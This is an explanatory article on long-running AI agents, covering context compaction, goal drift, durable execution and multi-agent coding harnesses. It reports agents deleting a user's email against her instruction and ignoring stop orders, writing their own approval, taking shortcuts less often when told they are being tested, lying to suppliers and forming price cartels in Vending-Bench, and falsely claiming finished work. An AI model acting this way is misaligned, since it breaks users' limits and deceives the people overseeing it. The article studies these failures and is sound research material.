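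The cause is less certain than the deletion. Yue said that the workflow had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. Her firsthand account is the best explanation available, but CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that there are no public session logs and no technical report from OpenClaw's developers. CoClaw also says that Yue had encouraged the agent to be proactive, but her own posts contradict this. She wrote that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but might have missed one and hadn't figured that part out yet.

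A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent didn't obey her orders to stop, which she sent after the deletions began. The public evidence doesn't show whether the model read those orders and carried on, or the harness didn't deliver them in time.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether compaction could cause this kind of failure. Their agent ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it an inbox of 460 emails, asked it to suggest which ones to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the context at 100,000 tokens and then sent a neutral message such as "Keep going." They made 20 compacted histories and continued each one five times, with a different message each time.

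No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents deleted email in 30 of the 100 sessions afterward. They did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where it did not (37%). In one case, the summary also changed the task from making suggestions to deleting promotional email and spam.

Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent wrote its own approval and then acted on it. In another, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible, but it can't confirm what happened in her inbox. It also shows that an agent can disobey an instruction that is still in its context.

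### Context collapse

A summary can fail even when there is plenty of room in the context window. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes an agent that kept a written playbook of lessons from its tasks. After each task, a model rewrote the whole playbook. By step 60 the playbook had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut it to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no playbook.

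The paper calls this *context collapse*. The playbook's 18,282 tokens fit easily in a modern context window, so the model didn't need to shorten it. The collapse happened because a model rewrote the whole playbook whenever a new lesson arrived, which put every old lesson at risk. The paper's remedy is to store lessons as separate entries. A model proposes additions or changes to individual entries, and ordinary code merges them, so a bad update can damage one entry without erasing the rest.

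This was a single example, and the paper doesn't establish how often such collapses happen. But the 150-fold reduction is no more extreme than the average 182-fold compression in *Lost in Context Compaction*. The main difference is that an agent's raw history contains a lot of repetition, whereas a playbook has already had most of it removed.

### The information-channel argument

In a position paper, Wang and colleagues offer a theory of why long contexts need pruning. Their sixth principle treats the context window as a communication channel. In Claude Shannon's information theory, a channel has a capacity C, the most information it can carry reliably. If an environment has H(E) bits of uncertainty, a controller that learns about it through this channel leaves at least H(E) − C bits unresolved. Wang and colleagues argue that irrelevant text takes up capacity that useful text could use.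 They conclude that an agent should keep a passage only if the passage is expected to reduce uncertainty about future decisions by more than some threshold.

Capacity is rarely the limit, although the advice is reasonable. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a window of 100,000 tokens can carry up to about 1.7 million bits. In Serval's experiment, the model failed to use the correct count even though it was still in the context when the irrelevant text arrived.

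The paper's formula also gives every context a score of zero. It scores a context c by I(a; goal | c), the information that the agent's next action a shares with the correct goal, given c. But the paper defines the model as choosing its action from the context alone, so once c is fixed, the action carries no further information about the goal. The intended measure is presumably the information that the context carries about the right action.

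They then claim that a good summary of a failed debugging attempt has "strictly greater mutual information" with future correct actions than the full error trace it came from. Call the trace X, the summary S and the right action A. The information that X and S together carry about A can be split in two ways:

I(A; X) + I(A; S | X) = I(A; S) + I(A; X | S).

The term I(A; S | X) is what the summary adds for someone who already has the trace. If the summary was computed from the trace alone, it adds nothing, so

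I(A; S) = I(A; X) − I(A; X | S) ≤ I(A; X).

The data-processing inequality rules out the claim. A summary can't contain more information than its source unless its writer also used outside information, such as the result of a new test.

The idea behind the claim can be saved by taking the reader's limits into account. Mutual information assumes a perfect reader. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), Xu and colleagues instead ask how much a reader from a limited class V can get out of a text:

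I_V(X → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | X).

H_V(A | X) is the lowest average penalty any reader in the class can achieve with the text X, where the penalty is −log₂ p if the reader gives the right answer probability p. H_V(A) is the lowest average penalty without the text. If the class includes every possible reader, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information. For limited readers, processing a text can make more of its information usable.

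Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in any of four files, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. A long error trace contains enough evidence to identify the file with certainty, but the model fails to use all of it and gives the right file a probability of only 40%. A short summary names one file and is right 90% of the time, and the model gives that file a probability of 90%.

| | Full trace | Summary |
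|---|---|---|
| Information about the right file | 2 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Information this model can use | 0.68 bits | 1.37 bits |

The summary contains less information than the trace but gives the model twice as much usable information, because the trace has already been searched. The same model can do this search in a separate call.

This version of the argument justifies compaction only for decisions that the writer of the summary anticipated. If the agent must next decide whether it may delete an email, a trace containing the user's instruction gives the answer, while a summary that names the right file is useless. The position paper's threshold could even lead the agent to discard such an instruction, because a rule that settles a yes-or-no question at one step in a thousand contributes an average of 0.001 bits per step, far less than a note about the file being edited. A better criterion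 would also weigh the harm of a wrong decision.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected rules | The harness sends the rules again after every summary | Someone has to identify the rules first | A few dozen tokens per rule |
| Sliding window | The harness keeps the newest messages and drops the oldest | The user's instructions are often the oldest messages | Almost nothing |
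| External files | The agent or harness saves text to disk | An agent may not know that it has forgotten something | Extra reading and writing |
| Retrieval | A search brings relevant old text back into the context | It can miss text, and what it adds can distract the model | Searches and extra tokens |
| Fresh contexts | A separate agent handles each subtask | Each handover is another summary | Extra model calls |

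Protecting the rules has the best evidence. In Chen's main tests it brought violations back to zero for all seven models and took about 47 tokens. It didn't make agents too cautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in an uncompacted history.

Chen's method needs rules that the harness can quote. Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead had a small model read every user message and list any lasting instructions. The list captured 90% to 95% of them, while the summaries alone captured 1% to 12%. On questions with one compliant and one non-compliant answer, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Reading 257 user messages took about 13 seconds. However, the method only adds to the list, so a ban could stay there after the user lifts it.

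Agents sometimes break rules that are in their context, so destructive actions still need an approval check in the harness. That check would have protected Yue's inbox whether the agent had lost the instruction or still had it and broke it.

A plain sliding window is the riskiest choice when an agent has rules to follow. Chen found violations in 38% of runs with a sliding window and 26% with a written summary. Keeping the oldest message as well as the newest ones brought the rate to zero, but that works only if the rule is in the oldest message. A safer way to save space is to clear old tool outputs and summarize the conversation only when necessary. Salle and colleagues found that this did about as well as summaries alone.

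Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. No model did better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent that has lost a rule has no particular reason to look for it. Files work better for rules when the harness loads them automatically. VelvetShark, an OpenClaw maintainer, writes in the guide *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass* that the program reloads certain files from disk every turn but by default cuts off any file longer than 20,000 characters. A rule at the end of a long file can therefore still be lost.

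Retrieval works much better for facts that the agent knows it needs, such as an earlier decision about prices, than for questions that depend on the whole history. Plain compaction also handles such questions poorly. Salle and colleagues cite a test in which a compacting agent built on GPT-5 scored 70.5 on a web-research benchmark but 0.1 on a task whose answer depended on almost every line of the input. Serval's list of codes improved the job it was meant to help but ruined the count, so anyone adding retrieval to an agent should also test the tasks it isn't meant to affect.

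VelvetShark warns that compaction also costs money, because providers charge about 90% less for text they have already processed, and a rewritten history loses that discount. But the shorter context soon saves more than this. Suppose compaction cuts a context from 150,000 tokens to 30,000. Each step before compaction cost as much as 15,000 full-price tokens at the discounted rate. Reading the old history to summarize it costs another 15,000, and the first step afterward costs 30,000. Every later step costs only 3,000, so the compaction pays for itself within about three more steps, ignoring the small cost of writing the summary. Losing information is a stronger reason than cost to avoid unnecessary compaction.

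Giving each subtask a fresh context keeps out irrelevant history and, as with MAKER, old mistakes that could encourage new ones. There is little evidence yet on whether this works better than good compaction, because Salle and colleagues left that comparison for future work. A fresh context can also leave out rules the agent should follow. After the incident, Yue's agent apologized and, according to VelvetShark, saved a rule in MEMORY.md that it must get explicit approval before acting. But OpenClaw doesn't load that file for subagents, so a subagent sent to clean up her inbox would start without the rule.

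## Staying on task and knowing when to change the goal

A subagent can't follow a rule it never receives, but an agent can also have all its instructions in context and still end up working on something else. To recognize when this happens, we need a definition of "on task" that lets the agent change course, because a long-running agent will learn things its user didn't know when writing the request.

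An agent is *on task* when it pursues its current goal in a reasonable way, within the limits that the user set or would obviously expect. That goal must be either the one the user gave or a revision that the evidence supports and the user has accepted. The agent can therefore change its plan freely within those limits, but it can only propose a change of goal.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to make product pages load in under two seconds. Prices must come live from the supplier, and the agent must leave the checkout alone. Goal drift is easy to confuse with four other things that might happen:

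| | Example | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal drift | The agent gradually turns to tidying old code that has no effect on speed | The goal is in its context, but its actions serve another one |
| Forgetting | Compaction drops the rule about the checkout, and the agent edits it | The agent complies once the harness restores the rule |
| Execution error | It compresses the wrong images | It is pursuing the right goal badly |
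| Stopping early | It speeds up one page and quits | Work remains, and it isn't pursuing any goal |
| Legitimate revision | It shows that the supplier takes three seconds to send a price, and the owner accepts prices up to a minute old | There is evidence for the change, and the owner agreed |

The agent's own explanation is a poor guide to which of these has happened. Bogdanov and colleagues designed a task in which an agent could take one point immediately or wait 20 steps to get two. Agents quit early in 17.6% of 84,540 runs, and most of those runs used small or older models. Agents that quit in the first six steps cited temptation 43% of the time, compared with 16% for those that quit in the last six, which more often cited fatigue or costs and benefits. But agents playing a child blamed temptation 54% of the time and agents playing an older person 19%, so the explanations partly reflect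 the assigned role.

### Two test cases

A research agent asked to find the maximum number of steps an LLM can reason through may discover that there is no single answer, because the number depends on the model, the task and whether the model writes out its reasoning. The agent is still on task if it presents this evidence, suggests a narrower question and waits for the user to agree, but not if it answers an easier question without telling the user.

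Wang and colleagues describe an agent that starts with the theoretical limits of LLM reasoning and ends up studying prompt-engineering benchmarks, through steps that each seem reasonable. The agent gets its new question from whatever it was reading last, whereas a legitimate change of question comes from a problem with the old one.

Similarly, after hundreds of edits, a coding agent may stop following the specification and try only to make the next test pass, even if that breaks the interface other programs rely on. The agent is then off task even if every test passes, because the owner wanted working software and the tests were only a way to check for it.

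But an agent that takes a shortcut at its first opportunity hasn't drifted, because its goal didn't change gradually. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it with a shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut this to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and covers a single environment, but forgetting can't explain it, since the line didn't repeat any part of the task. Reminding such an agent of its goal would probably do little to stop it from cheating.

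### Experiments on goal drift

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on managing a simulated stock portfolio, where each step was one trading quarter. The standing instructions set a goal, such as maximizing profit. The agent then received emails and news articles containing arguments for a conflicting goal, such as cutting emissions, but no orders to switch.

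The researchers measured the share of its available money that an agent invested in line with its goal, both without pressure (φ_b) and under pressure (φ_e):

drift = φ_b − φ_e, or 0 if that is negative.

An agent that goes from 80% to 60% has a drift score of 0.2. When the prompt stated the goal plainly, scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. A stronger prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift. Much of the original drift may therefore have come from how the agents interpreted their instructions. A fund manager might reasonably consider investors' complaints about pollution unless the instructions forbid it.

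In a harder test, agents were instructed to pursue profit temporarily and then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell a few old stocks. All four models were worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

To find the cause of drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its responses with random text, and drift rose with the number of random responses. They concluded that agents drift mainly by copying the pattern of their earlier behavior, much as self-conditioned models copy their earlier mistakes.

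The second test can count an execution error, as defined above, as goal drift. An agent that copies random text can't call the trading tools, so the formula gives it the maximum drift score even though it hasn't adopted another goal. Arike and colleagues also call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-step test with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift. But when the newer models took over a portfolio and message history from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal within ten steps.

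In another version, the inherited history included a planned change of goal. Most models recognized the current goal and invested new money correctly, but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, but it looks more like unfinished work, since these agents were pursuing the right goal with only part of the portfolio. The prompt's wording mattered here too, as GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly only when told explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held.

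Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in software in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. Each agent handled 12 requests in a small codebase under a standing rule, while comments in the code argued against that rule. Under one rule, the agent had to save time by relying on a stored login check instead of repeating it for sensitive operations. When comments urged better security, GPT-5 mini went from no violations to violating the rule in all ten runs by time step 9. When comments urged speed, it rarely broke the opposite rule, which required repeating the check.

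The pattern varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly kept to the speed rule, but Grok broke a privacy rule when comments argued that the data would be more useful without anonymization. The agents read more of such comments as they worked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a longer run from that of more persuasion. It does show that anyone who can edit a project's files may be able to persuade an agent to break its instructions.

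In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) divides drift into losing the intention and attaching it to the wrong object. In the shop example, an agent could stop working on speed or speed up the wrong page. The distinction is useful, but the experiment adds little evidence. Removing the component that stored the agent's plan raised the rate of abandoning the plan from 0% to 100% in the two runs where this was measurable. Abandonment meant departing from the plan that the missing component would have produced, so the result is nearly true by definition. The system also never completed a level of its test games in 52 runs, so following the plan wasn't achieving the goal either.

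### A year of running a vending machine

These experiments last from a dozen steps to a few hundred. Vending-Bench tests much longer runs by having a model manage a simulated vending machine business. According to Menon and colleagues' summary, the original version (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) showed that even capable models could fail catastrophically over more than 20 million tokens.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500, finds suppliers by searching the web, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. A full simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compared three new models with earlier ones:

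| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against other agents |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and made hiding duplicate deliveries a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

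The best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of declining performance. This is good evidence that they no longer break down in runs of this length, but weaker evidence that they don't drift from their goal, because an agent can be just as active while pursuing the wrong one.

A low balance doesn't prove drift either. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's result. Astra's activity was steady all year, so weak business decisions are a more likely explanation for the gap than a changed goal. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November after spending the year suspecting it was in a test. It mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

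The conduct column is more worrying. Under the instructions, only an agent's bank balance counted, so an agent that lied to a supplier was following its goal as written. It was still off task under the definition above, because most business owners would expect honesty without asking for it. Astra earned the most without lying, so a good score didn't require dishonesty.

Success in the simulation hasn't yet carried over to real business. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models invent and run real companies. In early December 2026, all 15 companies it listed were losing money, with 12 sales between them. The figures don't show whether the models drifted off task or stuck to bad ideas, since either would lead to the same losses.

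### A fast loop and a slow loop

Wang and colleagues base their remedy for drift on Ashby's idea of *ultrastability*. An ultrastable system has two feedback loops. The fast loop corrects everyday disturbances to keep the system within certain limits. The slow loop acts only when the fast one keeps failing, and it changes something more basic.

The thermostat from the first section can serve as the fast loop. Suppose the house should stay above 17 degrees, and the temperature outside falls to −15. The room settles at 16.5 degrees because the thermostat can't warm it further at its current settings. A slow loop would detect that the room had been too cold for hours. It could then make the heating respond more strongly, with 14 degrees of warming for each degree of shortfall instead of 9, which would bring the room to 17.7. Or it could lower the limit to 16, which the room would meet without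 getting any warmer.

Wang and colleagues describe the slow loop as changing the limits. Ashby's homeostat instead kept its limits fixed, and when it couldn't stay within them, it changed its internal connections until it found an arrangement that worked. Changing the method is much safer than changing the goal, so an agent should exhaust other methods before it proposes a different goal.

In the fast loop of the paper's design for coding agents, the harness puts a goal record back into the context every 20 to 50 steps. The record contains the original specification, the finished and unfinished items, and the requirements that are currently broken. If the same requirements stay broken for m checks in a row, the slow loop reformulates the goal or calls a human. The paper doesn't give a value for m.

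Here is how this might work for the shop, with a check every 30 steps and m set to 2:

| Step | Loads in under 2 seconds | Live prices | Checkout unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Broken | Done | Broken |
| 60 | Done | Broken | Done |
| 90 | Broken | Done | Done |
| 120 | Done | Broken | Done |

By step 30, the agent has altered the checkout while cleaning up some shared code. The agent sees this in the record and restores the checkout, which is an example of the fast loop. It then stores prices on the shop's own server, which makes the pages fast but leaves the prices out of date. When it removes the stored prices, the pages become slow again, so it tries another way of storing them.

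The paper gives two different rules for starting the slow loop. In one passage, the slow loop should start when the set of broken requirements fails to shrink, which happens here at steps 90 and 120. The formal recommendation is to start it only when the same requirements stay broken. The first rule is better because this agent keeps swapping one broken requirement for another, so under the second it could continue forever without starting the slow loop.

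Once the slow loop starts, the agent measures the supplier's response time at three seconds, so no change to the shop's code can deliver a live price within two seconds. The harness pauses the work and sends the owner this measurement with the choices: accept slightly old prices, accept slower pages or find another supplier. The owner accepts prices up to a minute old. The harness adds the new requirement to the record beside the old one, with the reason for the change.

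The agent could have reached the same clean record by rewriting the price test to accept old prices. For this reason, the harness should control the specification and the tests, and it should fill in the record from test results instead of asking the model. (A later section covers agents that can change their own goals and checks.)

The drift experiments support parts of the design, but no experiment supports the specific interval of 20 to 50 steps. Clear goals greatly reduced drift in the portfolio tests, and the list of unfinished items could help agents like those that bought the right stocks but forgot to sell the wrong ones. A reminder is less likely to help an agent that knows the goal and takes a shortcut anyway.

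### Monitoring the agent's own behavior

A goal record tracks results, while a monitor looks for patterns in the agent's actions. The simplest pattern is a loop, such as making the same edit and getting the same test failure three times. The harness can then interrupt the agent and require a different approach. Some repetition is fine, such as checking every few minutes whether a long job has finished. Giving the agent a separate wait command would let the monitor ignore those checks.

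A narrowing search is harder to detect. Wang and colleagues suggest calculating the entropy of a research agent's recent queries and sources. Eight queries on eight different subjects have an entropy of 3 bits. If seven of the eight are on one subject, the entropy falls to 0.54 bits. If the entropy fell below some threshold, the harness would prompt the agent to use new vocabulary and look for evidence against its current view. The harness shouldn't stop the agent, because a search also narrows when the agent is close to the answer.

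The position paper's claim that current agents lack monitors is wrong, since Claude Code limits repeated compaction and Khanal and colleagues' harness checks for repeated calls. Both monitors are simple and each catches only one kind of repetition, so a more defensible claim is that the monitors in use are narrow. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which appeared after the position paper, goes further by training a separate agent to supervise the work and steer it back when it drifts.

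Wang and colleagues also overstate what monitoring can do. They write that simple statistics could detect every failure caused by poor self-monitoring. But their list of such failures includes an agent that clicks "Confirm Delete" as readily as "Next", and a single click leaves no pattern to detect. Statistics would also miss an agent that drifts toward the wrong goal while making varied edits that all succeed.

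Direct checks on the requirements are better at catching that kind of drift. Saebo and colleagues used simple pattern matching to check whether each piece of code followed the rule, and found this more reliable than asking another model to judge. Pattern matching works only for rules that can be written as a pattern, such as a requirement that a setting be on or off.

### When the test or the goal is wrong

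For research agents, the position paper's fast loop compares each search query with the original question and flags queries that are too dissimilar. This is a poor test of drift. For the question about the theoretical limits of LLM reasoning, a search for "circuit depth of bounded-precision transformers" could be exactly what the agent needs, even though it shares no keywords with the question. A search for "LLM reasoning prompt benchmarks" shares two, but leads to the drift that the paper warns about. Software that compares meanings would do better than counting shared words, but it would still measure a query's topic rather than its purpose.

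A better test in the paper is to reject any query that doesn't refer to one of the agent's current hypotheses. A model can invent a connection, but a person or a second model can check the stated reason, whereas a similarity score comes without one.

A more basic objection is that the original goal may be wrong, in which case repeating it every 30 steps makes things worse. Menon and colleagues unintentionally provide an example. In their simulated emergency room, the instructions told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Messages and patient deaths pushed the agents to treat the sickest first. The scoring counted an agent that did so as drifting and gave a perfect score to one that kept sorting by insurance.

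The two-loop design wouldn't help here. Its slow loop starts when requirements stay unmet, but an agent that sorts a queue by insurance, or lies to make money for a vending business, meets all its requirements. The slow loop therefore also needs to start when there is evidence that meeting the goal is causing harm or defeating its purpose.

An agent that holds strongly to its goal can also fail to switch when the goal is legitimately changed. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the standing instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The thinking version of Sonnet usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Menon and colleagues warn that agents better at resisting drift may also be harder to correct.

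In the emergency-room experiment, the agent should tell the people in charge that patients are dying because of the rule and ask them to change it, rather than silently obeying or secretly reordering the queue. The drift experiments give no credit for this, because the portfolio and emergency-room scores depend only on how the agent invests or sorts the queue, and Saebo and colleagues exclude refusals from their count. A benchmark that rewarded agents for raising well-founded objections would better measure whether they can stay on task.

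## Running for weeks and using accumulated experience

People call an agent "long-running" for three different reasons, and each brings its own main problem:

| What makes it long | Example | What usually goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Many dependent steps | MAKER's million moves in the Towers of Hanoi | One error ruins everything after it |
| Hours of continuous work | An agent that builds an application overnight | The context fills up, and the agent loses track or stops early |
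| Weeks of occasional action | An agent that orders parts and waits for them to arrive | The program crashes or the world changes between two actions |

The stock-ordering agent might take only thirty steps in a month. *Long-running agents*, a manual from the web-hosting company Cloudflare, says such an agent "exists continuously but runs intermittently". The host shuts down idle agents to save money, so if 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 are running at any moment. An agent that has been shut down keeps only what it saved to disk.

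### Surviving a crash

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) uses a stock-ordering agent as its main example. The agent gets quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. Its program will probably restart during those weeks.

The simplest way to handle a crash is to rerun the whole job. In *Agent Reliability Is a Distributed Systems Problem*, the security company Abnormal describes doing this with an agent that classifies email. It worked while runs were short, but became a bottleneck once each run involved many calls to models and other services. Rerunning can also do damage. *Durable Agents* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that if an agent crashes after issuing a refund at step seven, the rerun will issue the refund again.

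*Durable execution* avoids most of this by recording the result of every step that touches the outside world. Suppose the agent needs 500 bearings:

1. The model asks for quotes, and the harness records the request.
2. The harness fetches the quotes and records them: $4.00 each from supplier A and $4.30 from supplier B.
3. The model chooses A, and the harness records the choice.
4. The program shuts down while the manager decides. Two days later the approval for $2,000 wakes it, and the harness records the approval.
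5. The harness sends the order and supplier A accepts it, but the program crashes before the harness can record this.

After the crash, the harness starts the program from the top. For steps 1 to 4, it reads the results from the record, which avoids paying for another model call or contacting the manager again. This is called *replay*. Step 5 has no recorded result, so the harness can't determine whether the order went out. The company may get 1,000 bearings if the harness sends the order again, or none if it doesn't.

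Better logging can't close this gap, because the order and the log entry are on different computers and a crash can always come between them. If the harness writes the entry before sending the order, the risk is that no order is placed, rather than two. The usual solution is to retry and let the supplier discard the duplicate. The harness attaches an *idempotency key*, an identifier that stays the same on every attempt. MetaCTO's *Durable Execution for AI Agents* suggests building it from the run number and step number. If the supplier's system already has an order with this key, it returns the original confirmation.

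The key prevents a duplicate order only if the harness has also recorded the model's choice of supplier. If the model is called again, it may choose supplier B, which has no record of the key and would accept a second order. MetaCTO therefore includes model calls among the results that the harness must record once and reuse.

The key only works if the supplier checks it. A supplier that takes orders by email can't do that, so the harness should look for a confirmation or ask a person before it tries again. Systems that do check keys may discard them after a day or so. If the harness was down over a long weekend, its retry could then create a duplicate order.

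Anthropic's service for hosting agents had a related problem. According to *Scaling Managed Agents*, the service first kept the log, the harness and the agent's files in a single container, an isolated environment on a server, and lost the whole session if the container failed. Anthropic then moved the log outside the container, so that a new harness can read it and continue from the last recorded event. The log also keeps the complete history after compaction. But a crash between an action and its log entry still leaves it unclear whether the action happened.

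### When the world changes during the wait

Prakash titles one part of the article "Durable is not the same as correct". If supplier A raises its price to $4.60 while the manager is deciding, replay still returns the old quote, as designed, and the order comes to $2,300 instead of the $2,000 the manager approved.

The harness should therefore fetch a new quote just before it orders, and go back to the manager if the total is too high. The price could still change between the check and the order, so the order should also state a maximum price and let the supplier reject it if the price is now higher. The harness should also check the stock again, since someone else may have bought bearings in the meantime. Old quotes are useful as a record of why the agent chose A, but the agent shouldn't treat them as current prices.

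Durable execution protects an agent from crashes but doesn't improve its decisions. Replay preserves mistakes too, so if the model misread a quote at step 3, every restart reuses the misreading.

An agent can also be wrong about what happened before the wait. *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a Google example in which an agent guides a new employee through two weeks of paperwork and deliveries. Saboo and Dong warn that a model that resumes after three days with a long history often invents steps, such as an approval that nobody gave. Their remedy is to store the current stage of the process as data outside the conversation, which makes sense even though they don't report how often the problem occurs. The harness can then refuse to place an order unless the record contains an approval, even if the model has invented one.

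### Handing work to a fresh session

Coding agents have a similar problem when one session ends and another takes over. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, compares it to engineers working in shifts, each with no memory of the shift before. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in two ways when Anthropic asked it to build a copy of the claude.ai website. It tried to build everything at once, ran out of context and left half-finished features with no explanation. Later, the agent in a new session would find that a lot was working and declare the job done.

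Anthropic's solution was to have the first session prepare files for all the later ones:

- A task list describes more than 200 features, with steps for checking each one, and initially marks them all as failing.
- A progress file records what each session did.
- Git, a version-control program, saves each version of the code with a description of the change.
- A script starts the application.

In each later session, the agent reads the progress file and the git history, builds one feature, saves the code and updates the notes. If it breaks something, it can go back to the last saved version. The task list makes it hard to finish early by mistake, since it shows which features are still failing. According to AI Engineer's notes from its European conference (2026), Anthropic's team wrote the list in the data format JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite it in that format.

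A weakness of this design is that the agent decides for itself whether a feature passes. In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic reported that agents confidently praise their own work even when it is mediocre. Rajasekaran added a planner, which turned a short request into a full specification, and a separate evaluator, which clicked through the finished application as a user would. The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment because at first it found real bugs but then gave reasons to approve the work anyway.

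*How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart* reports that a single agent took 20 minutes and $9 to build a program for making video games, while the full harness took 6 hours and $200. The single agent's games didn't respond to the controls, but the harness's version was playable. Each setup ran only once, and $200 would have paid for 22 attempts by the single agent, so the comparison doesn't establish that the harness was the best use of the money.

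Some of the harness soon became unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its context limit, and compaction didn't fix this, so Anthropic cleared the context completely between sessions. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets. Opus 4.6 then worked for over two hours on a music program without anyone dividing the work into features. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator was still useful in that run because it found that the sound recording button didn't record anything.

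### Coding runs of a week or more

The best-documented longer runs come from Anthropic and from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool:

| | C compiler (Anthropic) | Web browser (Cursor) | Code migration (Cursor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Length | Two weeks | Almost a week | Over three weeks |
| Agents | 16 | Hundreds at once | Not stated |
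| Output | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines | 266,000 additions, 193,000 deletions |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Result | Compiles Linux, with some help from another compiler | Works, but isn't meant for outside use | Passed early checks but needed careful review |

Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, reports that 16 agents spent two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions on a compiler, which translates source code into a program that a computer can run. The average session cost about $10 and, if all the agents worked around the clock, lasted less than three hours. The code, tests and notes lasted the full two weeks, but no single agent worked that long.

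Carlini put most of the effort into the tests. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes. The agents then got stuck on Linux, because compiling it is one enormous job. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the files, chosen at random. If Linux then failed, the bug had to involve one of the files GCC hadn't compiled, and different agents could look for different bugs.

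The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most test suites, but the programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produces with all its optimizations turned off. It still relied on GCC for an early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, where the code had to fit in 32 kilobytes and Claude's version took over 60. Carlini tried hard to fix several such limitations, but new changes kept breaking things that worked.

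Coordination was the hard part at Cursor. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes 20 agents that used one shared file to track who was doing what. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, but agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, so all 20 together got about as much done as two or three would. Carlini's agents also used locks, but Carlini reports no such trouble, probably because each task had its own lock file and agents rarely had to wait for the same one.

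After Cursor removed the locks, agents chose small, safe tasks and avoided the difficult ones. Cursor then tried putting one agent in charge of everything. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that this agent slept at random, stopped starting new workers and claimed to have finished when it hadn't. In the final design, planners only divide up the work, and each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code. The worker then sends its planner a note describing what it did, any concerns and any departures from the instructions. This system made 10 million tool calls in a week and saved up to about 1,000 changes an hour.

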